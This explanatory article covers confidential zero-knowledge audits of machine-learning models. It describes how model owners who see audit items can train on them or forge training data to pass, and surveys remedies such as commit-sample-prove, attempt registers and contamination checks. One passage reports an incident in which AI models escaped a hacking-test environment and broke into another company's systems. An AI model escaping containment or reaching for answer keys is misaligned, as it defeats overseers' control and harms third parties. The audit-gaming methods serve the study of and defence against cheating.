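# Fresh, generated and rotating test items in confidential AI model audits

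## What is a confidential model audit, and how do owners come to know its test items?

In a confidential model audit, the owner of a secret machine-learning model proves a claim about it to an auditor, usually that the model is accurate or fair. The auditor never sees the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Cryptographers call the owner the prover and the auditor the verifier. The auditor chooses the test and checks the proof. An audit item is a test input together with its correct answer or scoring rule. In most systems researchers have built so far, the owner reads the items while producing the proof and can then train its next model on them.

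*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model decides correctly, but the company refuses to hand it over because of privacy and competition concerns. The company also has a motive to cheat, since it saves money on every claim it denies.

The company could announce an accuracy figure, but the auditor would have to take its word for it. The auditor could instead send in old claims and look at the decisions that come back. This is a little better, but the company might use an accurate model, or human claims adjusters, for the auditor's claims and a model that approves less for its customers' claims. A confidential audit has to rule out both a made-up score and a system swapped in for the test.

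### The steps of an audit

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past claims and knows the right decision on each, and the company says its model gets at most 5% of them wrong.

The company commits to its model by feeding the weights h and a random string ρ into a public algorithm and publishing the short output, com = Commit(h; ρ), called the commitment. The commitment must be hiding, which means that it leaks nothing about the weights. It must also be binding, which means that the company cannot feasibly find different weights that fit the same com, so it cannot swap models after publishing the commitment.

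The auditor sends over the 1,000 claims. (In many published designs this happens before the commitment, and the order matters a great deal.) The company runs the model on every claim, counts the mistakes and divides by 1,000. It then builds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. Here the statement is that the company holds weights h and a string ρ that produce the published com, and that a model with those weights errs on at most 5% of the items in the set S. Both sides know com, S and the threshold, but only the company knows h and ρ.

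Such a proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest company with a true statement convinces the auditor. It must also be sound, meaning that a company with a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing, however it cheats. Luck and colleagues require a slightly stronger version, knowledge soundness, under which a company that passes must possess weights that make the statement true. Finally, the system must be zero-knowledge, meaning that the auditor learns nothing about the weights from the exchange except that the statement is true.

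If the proof is valid, the auditor certifies the model, for instance by signing com. The company can then attach a proof of inference to each decision it sends a customer. This second proof shows that the decision came from running the model committed to in com on that customer's claim, so a company that had deployed a different model could not produce it.

A fairness audit works the same way but uses a different formula. One common measure, demographic parity, compares the shares of claims that the model approves in two groups. The company proves that the gap between these shares on S is below a threshold.

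### Early systems

Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues built proofs of this kind for decision trees in 2020, as Luck and colleagues recount. Most early systems worked for only one type of model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented a toolkit for any model in ONNX, a widely used file format. The toolkit identifies a model by a hash of its weights, H(W), which serves as a fingerprint. The owner makes one proof for each item in a public dataset and bundles the proofs into an "evaluation attestation" that anyone can check. This bundle shows the model's output on every item, and a competitor could use those outputs to train a copy, so the paper also describes an aggregate proof that reveals only the final score.

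Generating the proofs was very slow for language models. One proof took 0.1 seconds for a linear regression, 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters and 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000. A language model needs a separate inference for each token (roughly, each fragment of a word), so even a one-sentence answer required hours of computation to prove, though several machines could share the work.

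South and colleagues therefore proposed that owners "predict, then prove", which means answering the customer at once and supplying the proof later, or only when a customer issues a challenge. This weakens the guarantee a little, because a successful reply shows that the owner has a model with the certified hash that gives the disputed answer, but not that the owner used that model for the original answer. South and colleagues judged that challenges on enough varied inputs would make up for most of this weakness.

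Proving has since become much faster. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, although these times cover only the operators they benchmarked.

An owner can train a model to do well on one particular benchmark, serve exactly that model to everybody, and pass every check. South and colleagues concede this gap in their appendix, and speed does not help with it.

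### Why the owner sees the items

The zero-knowledge property of these audits keeps the owner's weights secret from the auditor, but the owner still sees the auditor's test items. Only the owner has the weights, so the owner has to run the model, and it needs the items to do that.

In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the owner commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then picks text sequences and sends them to the owner. The owner runs the model on the sequences, commits to the values that each layer computes, and proves layer by layer that each value follows from the one before. The auditor checks the proofs against its own copy of the sequences, which both parties hold as public input to the proof.

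Sharing the items can also save the auditor work, because the owner can then do most of the scoring. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study audits of this kind, in which the auditor can also query the model, in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. Let g be the gap between the deviation from a claim that the auditor should tolerate and the deviation it should catch. When the items come from the real world, the auditor has to collect on the order of 1/g² items and send them all to the owner, but needs to score only about 1/g of them itself. If g is 2 percentage points, the owner scores 2,500 items and the auditor scores 50, ignoring constant factors.

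Secure hardware can avoid this problem. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed compartment in a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a record of the code it has run. The owner uploads the encrypted model, the auditor uploads the encrypted test items, and the environment publishes only an aggregate result. This keeps the items hidden from the owner and the model hidden from the auditor. Customers can later get evidence that the model they are using is the one that was audited.

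Running the audit inside the compartment requires trust in the hardware vendor and costs more. In the prototype, which ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the compartment, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect hardware with protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would make the result more trustworthy but the test items less safe, since a breach of any one compartment would leak them.

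Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation as a further option. These cryptographic methods let parties compute a joint result while each keeps its inputs private. Luck and colleagues leave the overhead of using them in this setting to future work. For the ordinary proof-based audit, they assume that the owner learns the test items.

### Two moments of exposure

An exposed item is an audit item whose content the owner has seen. What the exposure is worth depends on when it happens.

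An owner can learn the test items before it finalizes its model, most obviously when the test is a public benchmark that anyone can download. Items can also leak. Luck and colleagues observe that a company auditing another company's model typically discloses its test set to the supplier and has no way to ensure that the supplier finished the model first. They examined nine published certification systems and judged six at least partly vulnerable to an owner that tailors its training data to pass. Several of the papers did not state when the owner receives the items, or proposed using public datasets for the audit.

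Reusing a test set can also expose it, even when the auditor tries to keep it private. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on audits of synthetic data, treats unrestricted and unrecorded reuse as enough to void the audit's guarantee. A party that knows which records are in the set, perhaps from a published list of sampled record numbers, can reconstruct their hidden labels from the answers to repeated queries.

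An owner who knows the test items in advance can overfit, which means fitting the model to those items instead of to the task. Couteau and colleagues point out that overfitting requires only the items themselves. In one demonstration by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the audit items and under 30% on fresh samples from the same population.

The other moment comes during the audit, after the commitment. The owner now reads the items but can no longer change the model under test, because the commitment binds it. For this audit the exposure is harmless. It matters for the next one, and there usually is a next one: any retraining or fine-tuning produces new weights, which the old commitment does not fit. Call one complete audit in such a series an audit cycle. Two cycles look like this:

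| Step | Event | Items the owner has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner trains model 1 | Any public, leaked or reused items |
| 2 | Owner commits to model 1 | The same |
| 3 | Auditor sends item set A | Set A as well |
| 4 | Owner proves model 1's score on A and deploys the model | Set A as well |
| 5 | Owner trains model 2 | Set A as well |
| 6 | Owner commits to model 2 | Set A as well |
| 7 | Auditor sends item set B | Sets A and B as well |
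| 8 | Owner proves model 2's score on B | Sets A and B as well |

Exposure at step 1 threatens the first audit, while exposure at step 3 threatens the second, because the owner can train on set A throughout step 5. If set B repeats A, the second audit is like a public benchmark for the owner, even though the owner committed before the auditor sent anything at step 7. Partial overlap gives the owner a partial advantage, and resemblance alone may do the same if both sets come from the same narrow source. A rival that faces its first audit at step 7 does not have this advantage, because it has never seen A.

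### What a proof about fixed items leaves open

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes what cryptographers call computational integrity as assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. The audit proof gives this assurance for one program, the committed model, and one input, the set S. S is part of the statement being proved, and soundness covers only that statement.

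A proven error rate can mean little if the insurer knows the 1,000 claims in advance. The insurer could build a model that stores the right decision for each of them and denies every other claim, then commit to this model and prove that its error rate on the 1,000 claims is zero. The proof would be valid because the statement is true. A customer with a good claim outside that set would later receive a denial, along with a correct proof that the certified model issued it.

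But the auditor wanted to know the error rate over the audit distribution, the population of claims that the audit is about and from which its items are drawn. The rate on S is a good estimate of this rate if S is a large enough random sample and the model does not depend on which items the auditor drew. The lookup-table insurer violates the second condition. An audit item is fresh if the auditor draws it independently of the model and the owner has not seen it before fixing the model. Freshness lets a proof about 1,000 claims support a conclusion about the rest, but a zero-knowledge proof of a score does not guarantee that the items are fresh.

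Some researchers have tried to do without test items. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a fairness proof on a public dataset holds only for that dataset. They instead prove a bound on unfairness from the model's weights and aggregate population statistics, such as those a census office publishes. They did this for a network of 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) address accuracy on unseen data, which they say nobody can certify directly because the true distribution is unknown. They instead measure how sharply the training loss rises after a series of small random changes to the weights, since models whose loss rises less tend to do better on new inputs.

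Both methods remove the exposure problem, but neither measures how often a model decides wrongly, so an auditor who wants to know that about the insurer's model still needs claims to test it on. A bound on unfairness may also be loose, and the link between sharpness and performance is largely empirical. Tan and colleagues must also assume that someone has authenticated the training data, so that the owner cannot forge it.

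### The remedies

The auditor can require the owner to commit to the model before anyone draws the items, an order that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove. It can use each item only once. It can collect new items from the world for each cycle, after the owner has finished training. It can also generate items and answers with a program that starts from a short random value, the seed. Couteau and colleagues suggest taking the randomness from something public and hard to guess, such as a lottery draw.

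If the owner has already seen the items, the auditor can instead try to establish whether it trained the model on them. The auditor can plant trap items, which have randomly chosen wrong answers that a model would repeat consistently only if it had trained on them. It can also plant canary strings, unique pieces of text that it can recognise in training data or in a model's output. If it has planted neither, it can look for statistical signs of contamination, a rise in the score that comes from information about the test and not from the ability being tested. Or it can require the owner to prove that it didn't train on the items. The owner would then supply a proof of training, which shows that the committed weights result from a stated procedure on committed data, and a non-membership proof, which shows that the exposed items are absent from that data.

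## What does an owner gain by training on known audit items?

By training on known audit items, an owner can separate its model's score on the audit set from the model's performance on the audit distribution, D. Luck and colleagues express this gap with two conditions. Write f(h, S) = 1 when a model with weights h passes the test on a set S, for instance by erring on at most 5% of its items. The zero-knowledge proof establishes f(h, S_audit) = 1. The auditor wants a stronger property, F:

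F(h) = 1 if and only if Pr[ f(h, S_test) = 1 ] > p, where S_test is a new random sample from D.

Here p is a probability that the auditor considers high enough. The second condition, which does not follow from the first, is that the model should also pass on test sets nobody has drawn yet.

The insurer with the lookup table meets only the first. Suppose 40% of claims deserve approval. The insurer's model denies every claim outside the auditor's set, so its true error rate is 40%, and it would fail almost any fresh test with a 5% error limit.

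Such a gap would be extremely unlikely if the owner had fixed the model without knowing the items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the error rate on n random items differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 1,000 items, the chance of a difference of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.4%, and the chance of a difference of 40 points or more is below one in 10^138. This bound holds only if the model is independent of the items, and the insurer's model is not. *AuditLock* puts a similar condition on its guarantee, which covers a candidate chosen by any rule that does not use the audit outcomes.

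### The attack on decision trees

Luck and colleagues model the gap as a game. A referee draws the audit set from D and gives it to the owner, who returns a model and a training set. The owner wins if the model passes on the audit set, lacks property F, and serves the owner's purpose. The insurer's purpose might be to deny more than 90% of claims.

An auditor could also demand a proof that the owner ran a standard training algorithm correctly on committed data. The attack by Luck and colleagues still works, because the owner does train the model correctly and tampers only with the training data, which it prepares using its knowledge of the audit items. For decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of threshold tests on the input, Luck and colleagues prove that the attack can always succeed if training continues until each end point of the tree holds examples of only one label.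 The finished tree gives the correct decision on every audit item but denies any claim that is not nearly identical to one of them.

They tried the attack on six public datasets from fairness research, including census employment records and credit-default data. For each dataset, they reserved 30% of the records to measure real performance and gave the owner an audit set of 1,000 records, or 500 for the smaller German Credit dataset.

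One of these attacks produced the model with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and under 30% on fresh records. Few owners would want a yes-or-no model that does worse than a coin toss, but the result shows how freely an owner can set the two numbers. Another experiment, on the employment records, came closer to what an insurer would want. As Luck and colleagues strengthened the attack, the model's denial rate stayed near that of an honest model on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh records. Its accuracy approached 100% on the audit set and fell to about 60% on fresh records, roughly what a model would score on that population by denying everyone.

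Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three datasets, the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable decisions was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on other records. A gap of 1 means the model approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

### Knowing only some of the items

Luck and colleagues also report that the attacks work when the owner knows only a small fraction of the audit set. Their experiments do not isolate this effect, because one setting controls both the share of audit items the owner exploits and the share of other training records the owner corrupts.

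For accuracy audits, some arithmetic limits what partial knowledge can be worth. Suppose the owner knows a share k of the items and gets all of those right. The remaining items are still fresh, so the model's expected accuracy on them equals its true accuracy, a. Its expected audit score is therefore k + (1 − k)a. The score exceeds the true accuracy by k(1 − a), which can never be more than k. If the auditor demands 95%, the least accurate model that passes on average looks like this:

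| Share of items the owner knows | Lowest true accuracy that scores 95% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

Knowing a tenth of the items hardly helps this owner. If it knows half, it can hide an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, and if it knows nine tenths, it can pass by answering the rest with a coin toss. A few leaked items therefore do little damage to a strict accuracy audit, but an audit that mostly reuses last year's items is close to worthless.

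### Why simple checks on the training data failed

The auditor might try to catch the tampering by comparing the owner's committed training data with the audit set. Honestly collected data should look like a sample from the same population as the audit set, and earlier researchers have proposed ways to compare the two without revealing the data.

Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two samples, and Levene's test, which compares their spread. They applied each test to one feature at a time and detected none of the forged datasets at the usual 5% significance level. The forged data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. A larger t-statistic indicates a bigger difference, and for age among people with one of the two labels in the employment records, it averaged 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data.

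Luck and colleagues also prove that an owner can always construct data that passes Welch's test, and that many other summary statistics have the same weakness. Extreme test results might make an auditor suspicious, but an owner who weakens the attack to avoid them is more likely to fail the audit. Luck and colleagues doubt that other statistical tests would do better, but have not tried them.

### How far the results extend

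The proof covers single decision trees. It does not apply to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees (500 in this experiment), but a modified attack evaded accuracy audits on all three datasets that Luck and colleagues tried.

The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On the employment records, networks averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit set and 69.83% on held-out data over ten runs. An auditor relying on the audit set would badly overestimate their accuracy, by 19 points, but these networks would still fail an audit that required 95%. Luck and colleagues also chose networks with a few very wide layers to encourage memorisation. It is not yet known how the attack depends on a network's capacity.

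Luck and colleagues reviewed the design of nine published schemes, and they stress that the schemes' cryptography is sound. Six of the schemes are vulnerable, and their weaknesses are of two kinds. Three of the six (the decision-tree proofs of Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for a classical machine-learning pipeline) are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which their designers suggest as an option. Luck and colleagues say these three could adopt commit-sample-prove.

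In the other three schemes, the owner supplies the data. Confidential-PROFITT checks fairness on the owner's own training records, and P2NIA checks it on synthetic records that the owner generates from such data. Confidential-DPproof uses no audit items. It certifies that the owner followed a training procedure designed to limit how much any one person's record can influence the model, but the owner can undermine that limit by tampering with the records. Fresh audit items would not help there, because the weakness does not depend on the owner having seen audit items in advance.

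Three schemes resist the attack. Kang and colleagues have the owner commit to the model before the client reveals the test set. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case, and OATH keeps checking fairness on customers' queries after deployment. None of the three gives a formal guarantee for the whole population.

### How much exposure a language model needs

Luck and colleagues did not test language models. A decision tree can fit a single example exactly, but a test item that appears once among the billions of words a language model learns from may have little effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect grows as test items are repeated in the training data.

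Schaeffer and colleagues trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of number of copies and model size, using five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter. The models had to write out a solution to each problem, and a program checked whether the final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference.

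Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models when the training text contained up to about 10 copies of the test set, but jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than those of uncontaminated models. But models this small could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about a capable model that partly remembers a problem and reasons through the rest.

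A more sensitive measure registered exposure much earlier. Cross-entropy loss measures how improbable a model finds the reference solutions, and it usually falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

C is the compute, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated E at 3.594 for clean training text. When the text included one copy of the test set, almost all the models had a loss below that value, so by this estimate one copy helped them more than unlimited training on clean text would. With 316 copies, the estimate of E itself fell to 0.0347. The comparison with unlimited training extrapolates from a curve fitted to small models, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that it may conflict with other research on whether models memorise text they have seen once.

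Memorised solutions also proved fragile in several ways:

- **Further training on new text.** In the 34-million-parameter models, more fresh text worsened the loss on the test problems once the original text held about 32 copies of them. In the 93-million-parameter models, this happened with a single copy.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on MATH's separate practice problems improved the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, and worsened it for models that had seen more.
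- **Random sampling.** Models often choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination.
- **Long answers.** Every further token is another chance to stray from the memorised text. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

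This fragility does little to protect an approve-or-deny audit, because the model has to recall only one word per claim. The effect of exposure in an earlier audit cycle might fade if the owner trains the model on plenty of other text, but an owner who wants to keep the advantage can train on the items again.

The figure of 100 copies should not reassure an auditor either. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the copies into ordinary web text, much as accidental contamination would. A cheating owner can choose when and how often its model sees the items, and could fine-tune directly on them, which the study did not test. The study covered only one benchmark and one model design, with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the thresholds may shift with scale.

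### Five routes into a score

The experiments so far concern models that trained on the test items themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model. It classifies them by whether the information arrives during training or during the test and, if during training, by what the information is about. The insurance examples below are not from the paper.

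| Route | What reaches the model | Insurance example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | The owner trains on the auditor's claims | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | The auditor writes items from case files that the owner already holds | Track sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The later outcome | The item asks whether a claim will prove fraudulent, and the training data include the verdict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
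| Distributional | The pattern that items share | Every claim follows one template | Vary names and numbers, or generate new items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A model with web access looks up the case | Isolate the run and review its record |

Angulo and colleagues claim that holding items out, or keeping the test set private, prevents only direct exposure. This is partly true by definition, since they call an exposure direct exactly when holding the items out would have prevented it. Exposure to a reworded or translated item still counts as direct. They cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. That result makes it harder to assume that the failure to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found in small models would also occur in larger ones.

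The claim matters in practice because the other four routes stay open even when nobody leaks anything. The derivative route is a particular danger in a confidential audit because the owner may be the original source of the material. If an auditor builds its test from the insurer's past claim files, the insurer may have trained on them long before the auditor chose any items.

Whether it matters that a model has learned the distribution of the test items depends on what the auditor wants to establish. A model that has learned the patterns in a given population of insurance claims deserves its score if the auditor wants to measure accuracy on that population. But if the auditor treats the score as evidence of sound reasoning about insurance claims in general, a model that has only learned a template can mislead them. Angulo and colleagues say that this kind of contamination changes what a score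 measures. The problem is a more practical worry when a program generates all the items, because the owner may be able to learn the program's patterns.

The acquired route is open only to a model that can draw on more than its weights and the input, such as an agent that can search the web or read files. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking abilities, escaped the test environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and Angulo and colleagues use the case only to show that isolation can fail.

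The five categories are hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders applied them, along with three other reporting questions, to 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, the coders' agreement on individual questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the lowest values arose because both coders almost always recorded a control as absent. Only 5% of the 38 documents in the final count fully described a control against direct contamination, and none addressed all five routes. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested the categories against a broad set of documented contamination cases.

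## Does it help to fix the model before the items are drawn?

Fixing the model first helps in a single audit. If the owner commits to its model before the auditor draws the items, the owner cannot fit the model to them, and the score is good evidence about the whole audit distribution. Luck and colleagues built their commit-sample-prove protocol on this order and proved what an auditor can conclude when a model passes. Their theorem covers one run of the protocol with one model and includes no rules for updates, repeated attempts or withdrawals.

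### The protocol

1. The owner commits to its weights and sends the commitment, com, to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n items independently from the audit distribution D and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the weights behind com pass a test f on those items.
4. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects com.

The vulnerable designs have the same steps, but the auditor draws the test items before the model is committed. Reversing that order is enough to defeat the insurer with the lookup table, because the table would have to store the right decisions for claims that the auditor has not yet drawn.

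A fixed model has a fixed true error rate, and each new item is like a toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" at that rate. Over many items, the share of wrong answers settles near the true rate. But an owner who chooses the weights after seeing the items can search through all the models it might commit to and pick one that happens to be right on these n items, so the share of wrong answers may not be close to that model's true error rate.

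This reasoning holds however the owner arrived at the weights. Luck and colleagues allow for an owner who forges all its training data or even sets the weights by hand, so the auditor doesn't need the training data or a proof of training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The auditor wants to establish F, a property over the whole distribution, by running a test f on a sample, but a sample can't reliably separate models that fall just on either side of a threshold. A model that errs on 5.00% of all claims and one that errs on 5.01% would get nearly the same results on 10,000 items, so no test of that size could reliably pass one and fail the other. Luck and colleagues therefore add a relaxed property, F̃, which is slightly easier to satisfy than F. The test must pass models that have F and fail models that lack F̃. It may pass or fail models that have F̃ but not F.

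Two error rates describe how well a test does this. The false-fail rate is the highest chance that a model with F fails, and the false-pass rate is the highest chance that a model without F̃ passes. If the commitment and the proof system are secure, the theorem gives two guarantees:

- An honest owner whose model has F fails with at most the false-fail rate.
- An owner whose model lacks F̃ passes with at most the false-pass rate plus κ, the normally tiny chance of cheating the proof system itself.

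The proof would be short if only one set of weights fitted each commitment, because the model would be fixed once the owner published com, and the false-pass rate would apply directly to items drawn afterwards. Most practical commitments are weaker. Other weights may fit the same com, although nobody can feasibly find them. Luck and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which an algorithm runs the owner's side of the protocol, extracts the weights used, rewinds to just after the commitment, and repeats the run with new items. If the weights are the same both times, they did not depend on the second set of items, and the false-pass rate applies. If they differ, the algorithm has found two openings of one commitment, which the binding property rules out.

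### How many items an accuracy audit needs

Let t be the error rate the auditor is willing to tolerate and δ a margin for sampling error. Luck and colleagues define the three conditions like this:

- F: the true error rate is at most t.
- f: the measured error rate is at most t + δ.
- F̃: the true error rate is at most t + 2δ.

A model with a true error rate of t or less can fail only if the measured rate is more than δ above the true rate. A model with a true error rate above t + 2δ can pass only if the measured rate is more than δ below the true rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these deviations has probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²).

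With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, nδ² is 4 and the bound is 2e^(−8), or about 0.00067. With n = 40,000 and δ = 0.01, nδ² is again 4 and the bound is the same. (Luck and colleagues give both as "≤ 0.001".) Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For a tolerated error rate of 5%, the numbers are as follows, with a false-pass and a false-fail rate of at most 0.00067 in every row:

| Items | Margin δ | Auditor accepts if measured error is at most | Auditor concludes that true error is at most |
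|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | 7% |

An auditor who wants to certify a true error rate of at most 5% has to set t below 5%. With 10,000 items, the auditor would accept a measured rate of at most 3%, and only an owner with a true rate of 1% or less could count on passing. With 40,000 items, an owner with a true rate of up to 3% could count on passing, so extra items help honest owners as well as the auditor.

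The bound has to hold for every possible error rate, and it is very cautious when errors are rare. A normal approximation to the exact binomial probabilities suggests that about 2,100 items, instead of 10,000, would keep both rates below 0.00067 for t = 5% and δ = 2 points. Using fewer items would typically reduce the computation needed for the proof, and it would expose fewer items, since the audit exposes every item it uses.

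The false-pass rate is the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a model that passed is bad. If nearly every model that owners submit is bad, the share of certificates that are wrong will be higher than the false-pass rate of 0.00067.

### Why claims about small groups need more items

For demographic parity, the auditor compares two approval rates, each with its own sampling error, so Luck and colleagues use wider margins. The auditor accepts a measured gap of at most t + 2δ and concludes that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. Each error rate is at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of items from the smaller group, not the total.

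If one group makes up 10% of claimants, a random sample of 10,000 claims contains about 1,000 from that group. With δ = 0.02, the bound is then 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.001 requires about 10,400 claims from the smaller group, or a random sample of about 104,000. If the group makes up only 1% of claimants, the random sample would need about a million claims. If the auditor can sample each group separately, 10,400 claims from each are enough, whatever their shares of the population. Demographic parity compares only the model's decisions, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right decision for any of these claims.

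An overall accuracy certificate offers small groups little protection. A model certified to err on at most 9% of claims could wrongly deny every claim for a disease that accounts for 2% of them.

### What the certificate depends on

If some of the items leak before the commitment, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. An auditor who knew how much had leaked could still derive a weaker one. For example, if an owner knew a random tenth of 10,000 items and got all of them right, an auditor who accepts up to 7% measured error could conclude only that the true error rate is at most about 9.9%, instead of 9%. If the owner knew half, the limit would be 16.8%. But auditors rarely know the size of a leak. Drawing the items only after receiving com is safer than guarding a set drawn earlier, because until then there is no list to steal.

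The choice of population matters as much as the order of the steps. Luck and colleagues define D over a finite list of inputs with known answers. If that list is the insurer's archive, the insurer's model may already have memorised it. The model's error rate on D would then really be low and the theorem would hold, but the certificate would not cover next month's claims.

The certificate also covers only the committed weights, so even slight fine-tuning requires a new commitment, new items and a new proof. Proofs of inference stop the owner from deploying a different model under the old certificate, but they can be slow. In *OATH*, Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) estimate that an earlier optimised proof system would take about nine minutes to prove each query to ResNet-101, a fairly large image classifier.

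With their own system, customers avoid most of this wait. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to the query, so the owner cannot alter its records later. The auditor then checks a sample of the answered queries in zero knowledge, and the sample size it needs levels off as the number of queries grows. The extra step takes customers about 0.23 seconds, and the later audit takes 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

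Customers' queries are a steady source of new test items because they arrive after the owner has fixed the model, and they come from the people the model serves. OATH uses them to check fairness between groups. An accuracy audit would also need the right answer to each query, which the auditor may not learn for months. Luck and colleagues point out that OATH assumes the owner, the customers and the auditor do not collude. If the owner could sign up sham customers, it could choose some of its own test items.

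### Retries

Even with fresh items each time, a bad model will eventually pass if its owner can retry enough times. If each attempt has a false-pass rate of 0.00067, the chance of at least one false pass in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00067)^100, or about 6.5%. This holds even if the owner chooses each model based on earlier failures, as long as the owner commits to the model before the auditor draws the next set of items.

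An auditor can offset this by making each attempt stricter. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 0.00067 over k attempts, it can divide that figure by k and use enough items to reach the lower rate. With δ fixed at 2 points, the number of items per attempt is (8 + ln k)/(2δ²):

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a false pass with 10,000 items each time | Items per attempt that keep the total at 0.00067 |
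|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 12,900 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 15,800 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 18,600 |

The number of items per attempt grows slowly, but every attempt needs its own set, so 100 attempts would use up nearly 1.6 million items. If nobody has fixed the number of attempts in advance, the auditor can allot attempt number j a share 1/(j(j+1)) of the total, since these shares never add up to more than 1. The tenth attempt then needs about 15,900 items and the hundredth about 21,500.

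Models just above the acceptance line gain far more from retries than the table suggests. If the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 7% on 10,000 items, a model with a true error rate of 7.5% passes a single attempt about 3% of the time, but passes at least one of 100 attempts about 95% of the time. The theorem does not guarantee that this model will be rejected, since 7.5% is below t + 2δ = 9%, but a single audit would usually reject it. Unlimited retries remove this practical protection, and owners can plan on reaching the relaxed limit instead of the stated one.

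### Withdrawals and a register of attempts

An owner can also retry without recording a failure. In an accuracy audit, the owner receives the items with their correct answers, so it can work out its score before it sends a proof. If the score is too low, it can report a technical fault and withdraw. It has already seen all the items, so the auditor cannot treat them as fresh for that owner again. An owner could also commit to a dummy model just to collect labelled items.

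Luck and colleagues review nine schemes but describe a penalty for withdrawing after seeing the items in only one, by Kang and colleagues. In that scheme, the client also commits to its test set, and both sides put money into escrow before the client reveals the items. If the owner fails to prove the promised accuracy, or refuses to try, it forfeits its deposit. Otherwise, the client pays for the service. The client's commitment protects the owner too, because the client cannot swap in harder items later. To deter withdrawals, the owner's deposit has to exceed what it gains from seeing the items and hiding a failure. A sensible minimum is the cost of replacing the items.

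An auditor could go further and count attempts from the commitment. The owner would enter com in a public, time-stamped register before the auditor draws any items, and every entry without a valid proof by a deadline would count as a failure. This need not be harsh on owners with real technical problems, because an owner whose proving software crashes can repair it and prove the same com on the same items. Nothing the owner learns in the meantime can change the committed model, so a crash is no reason to issue new items.

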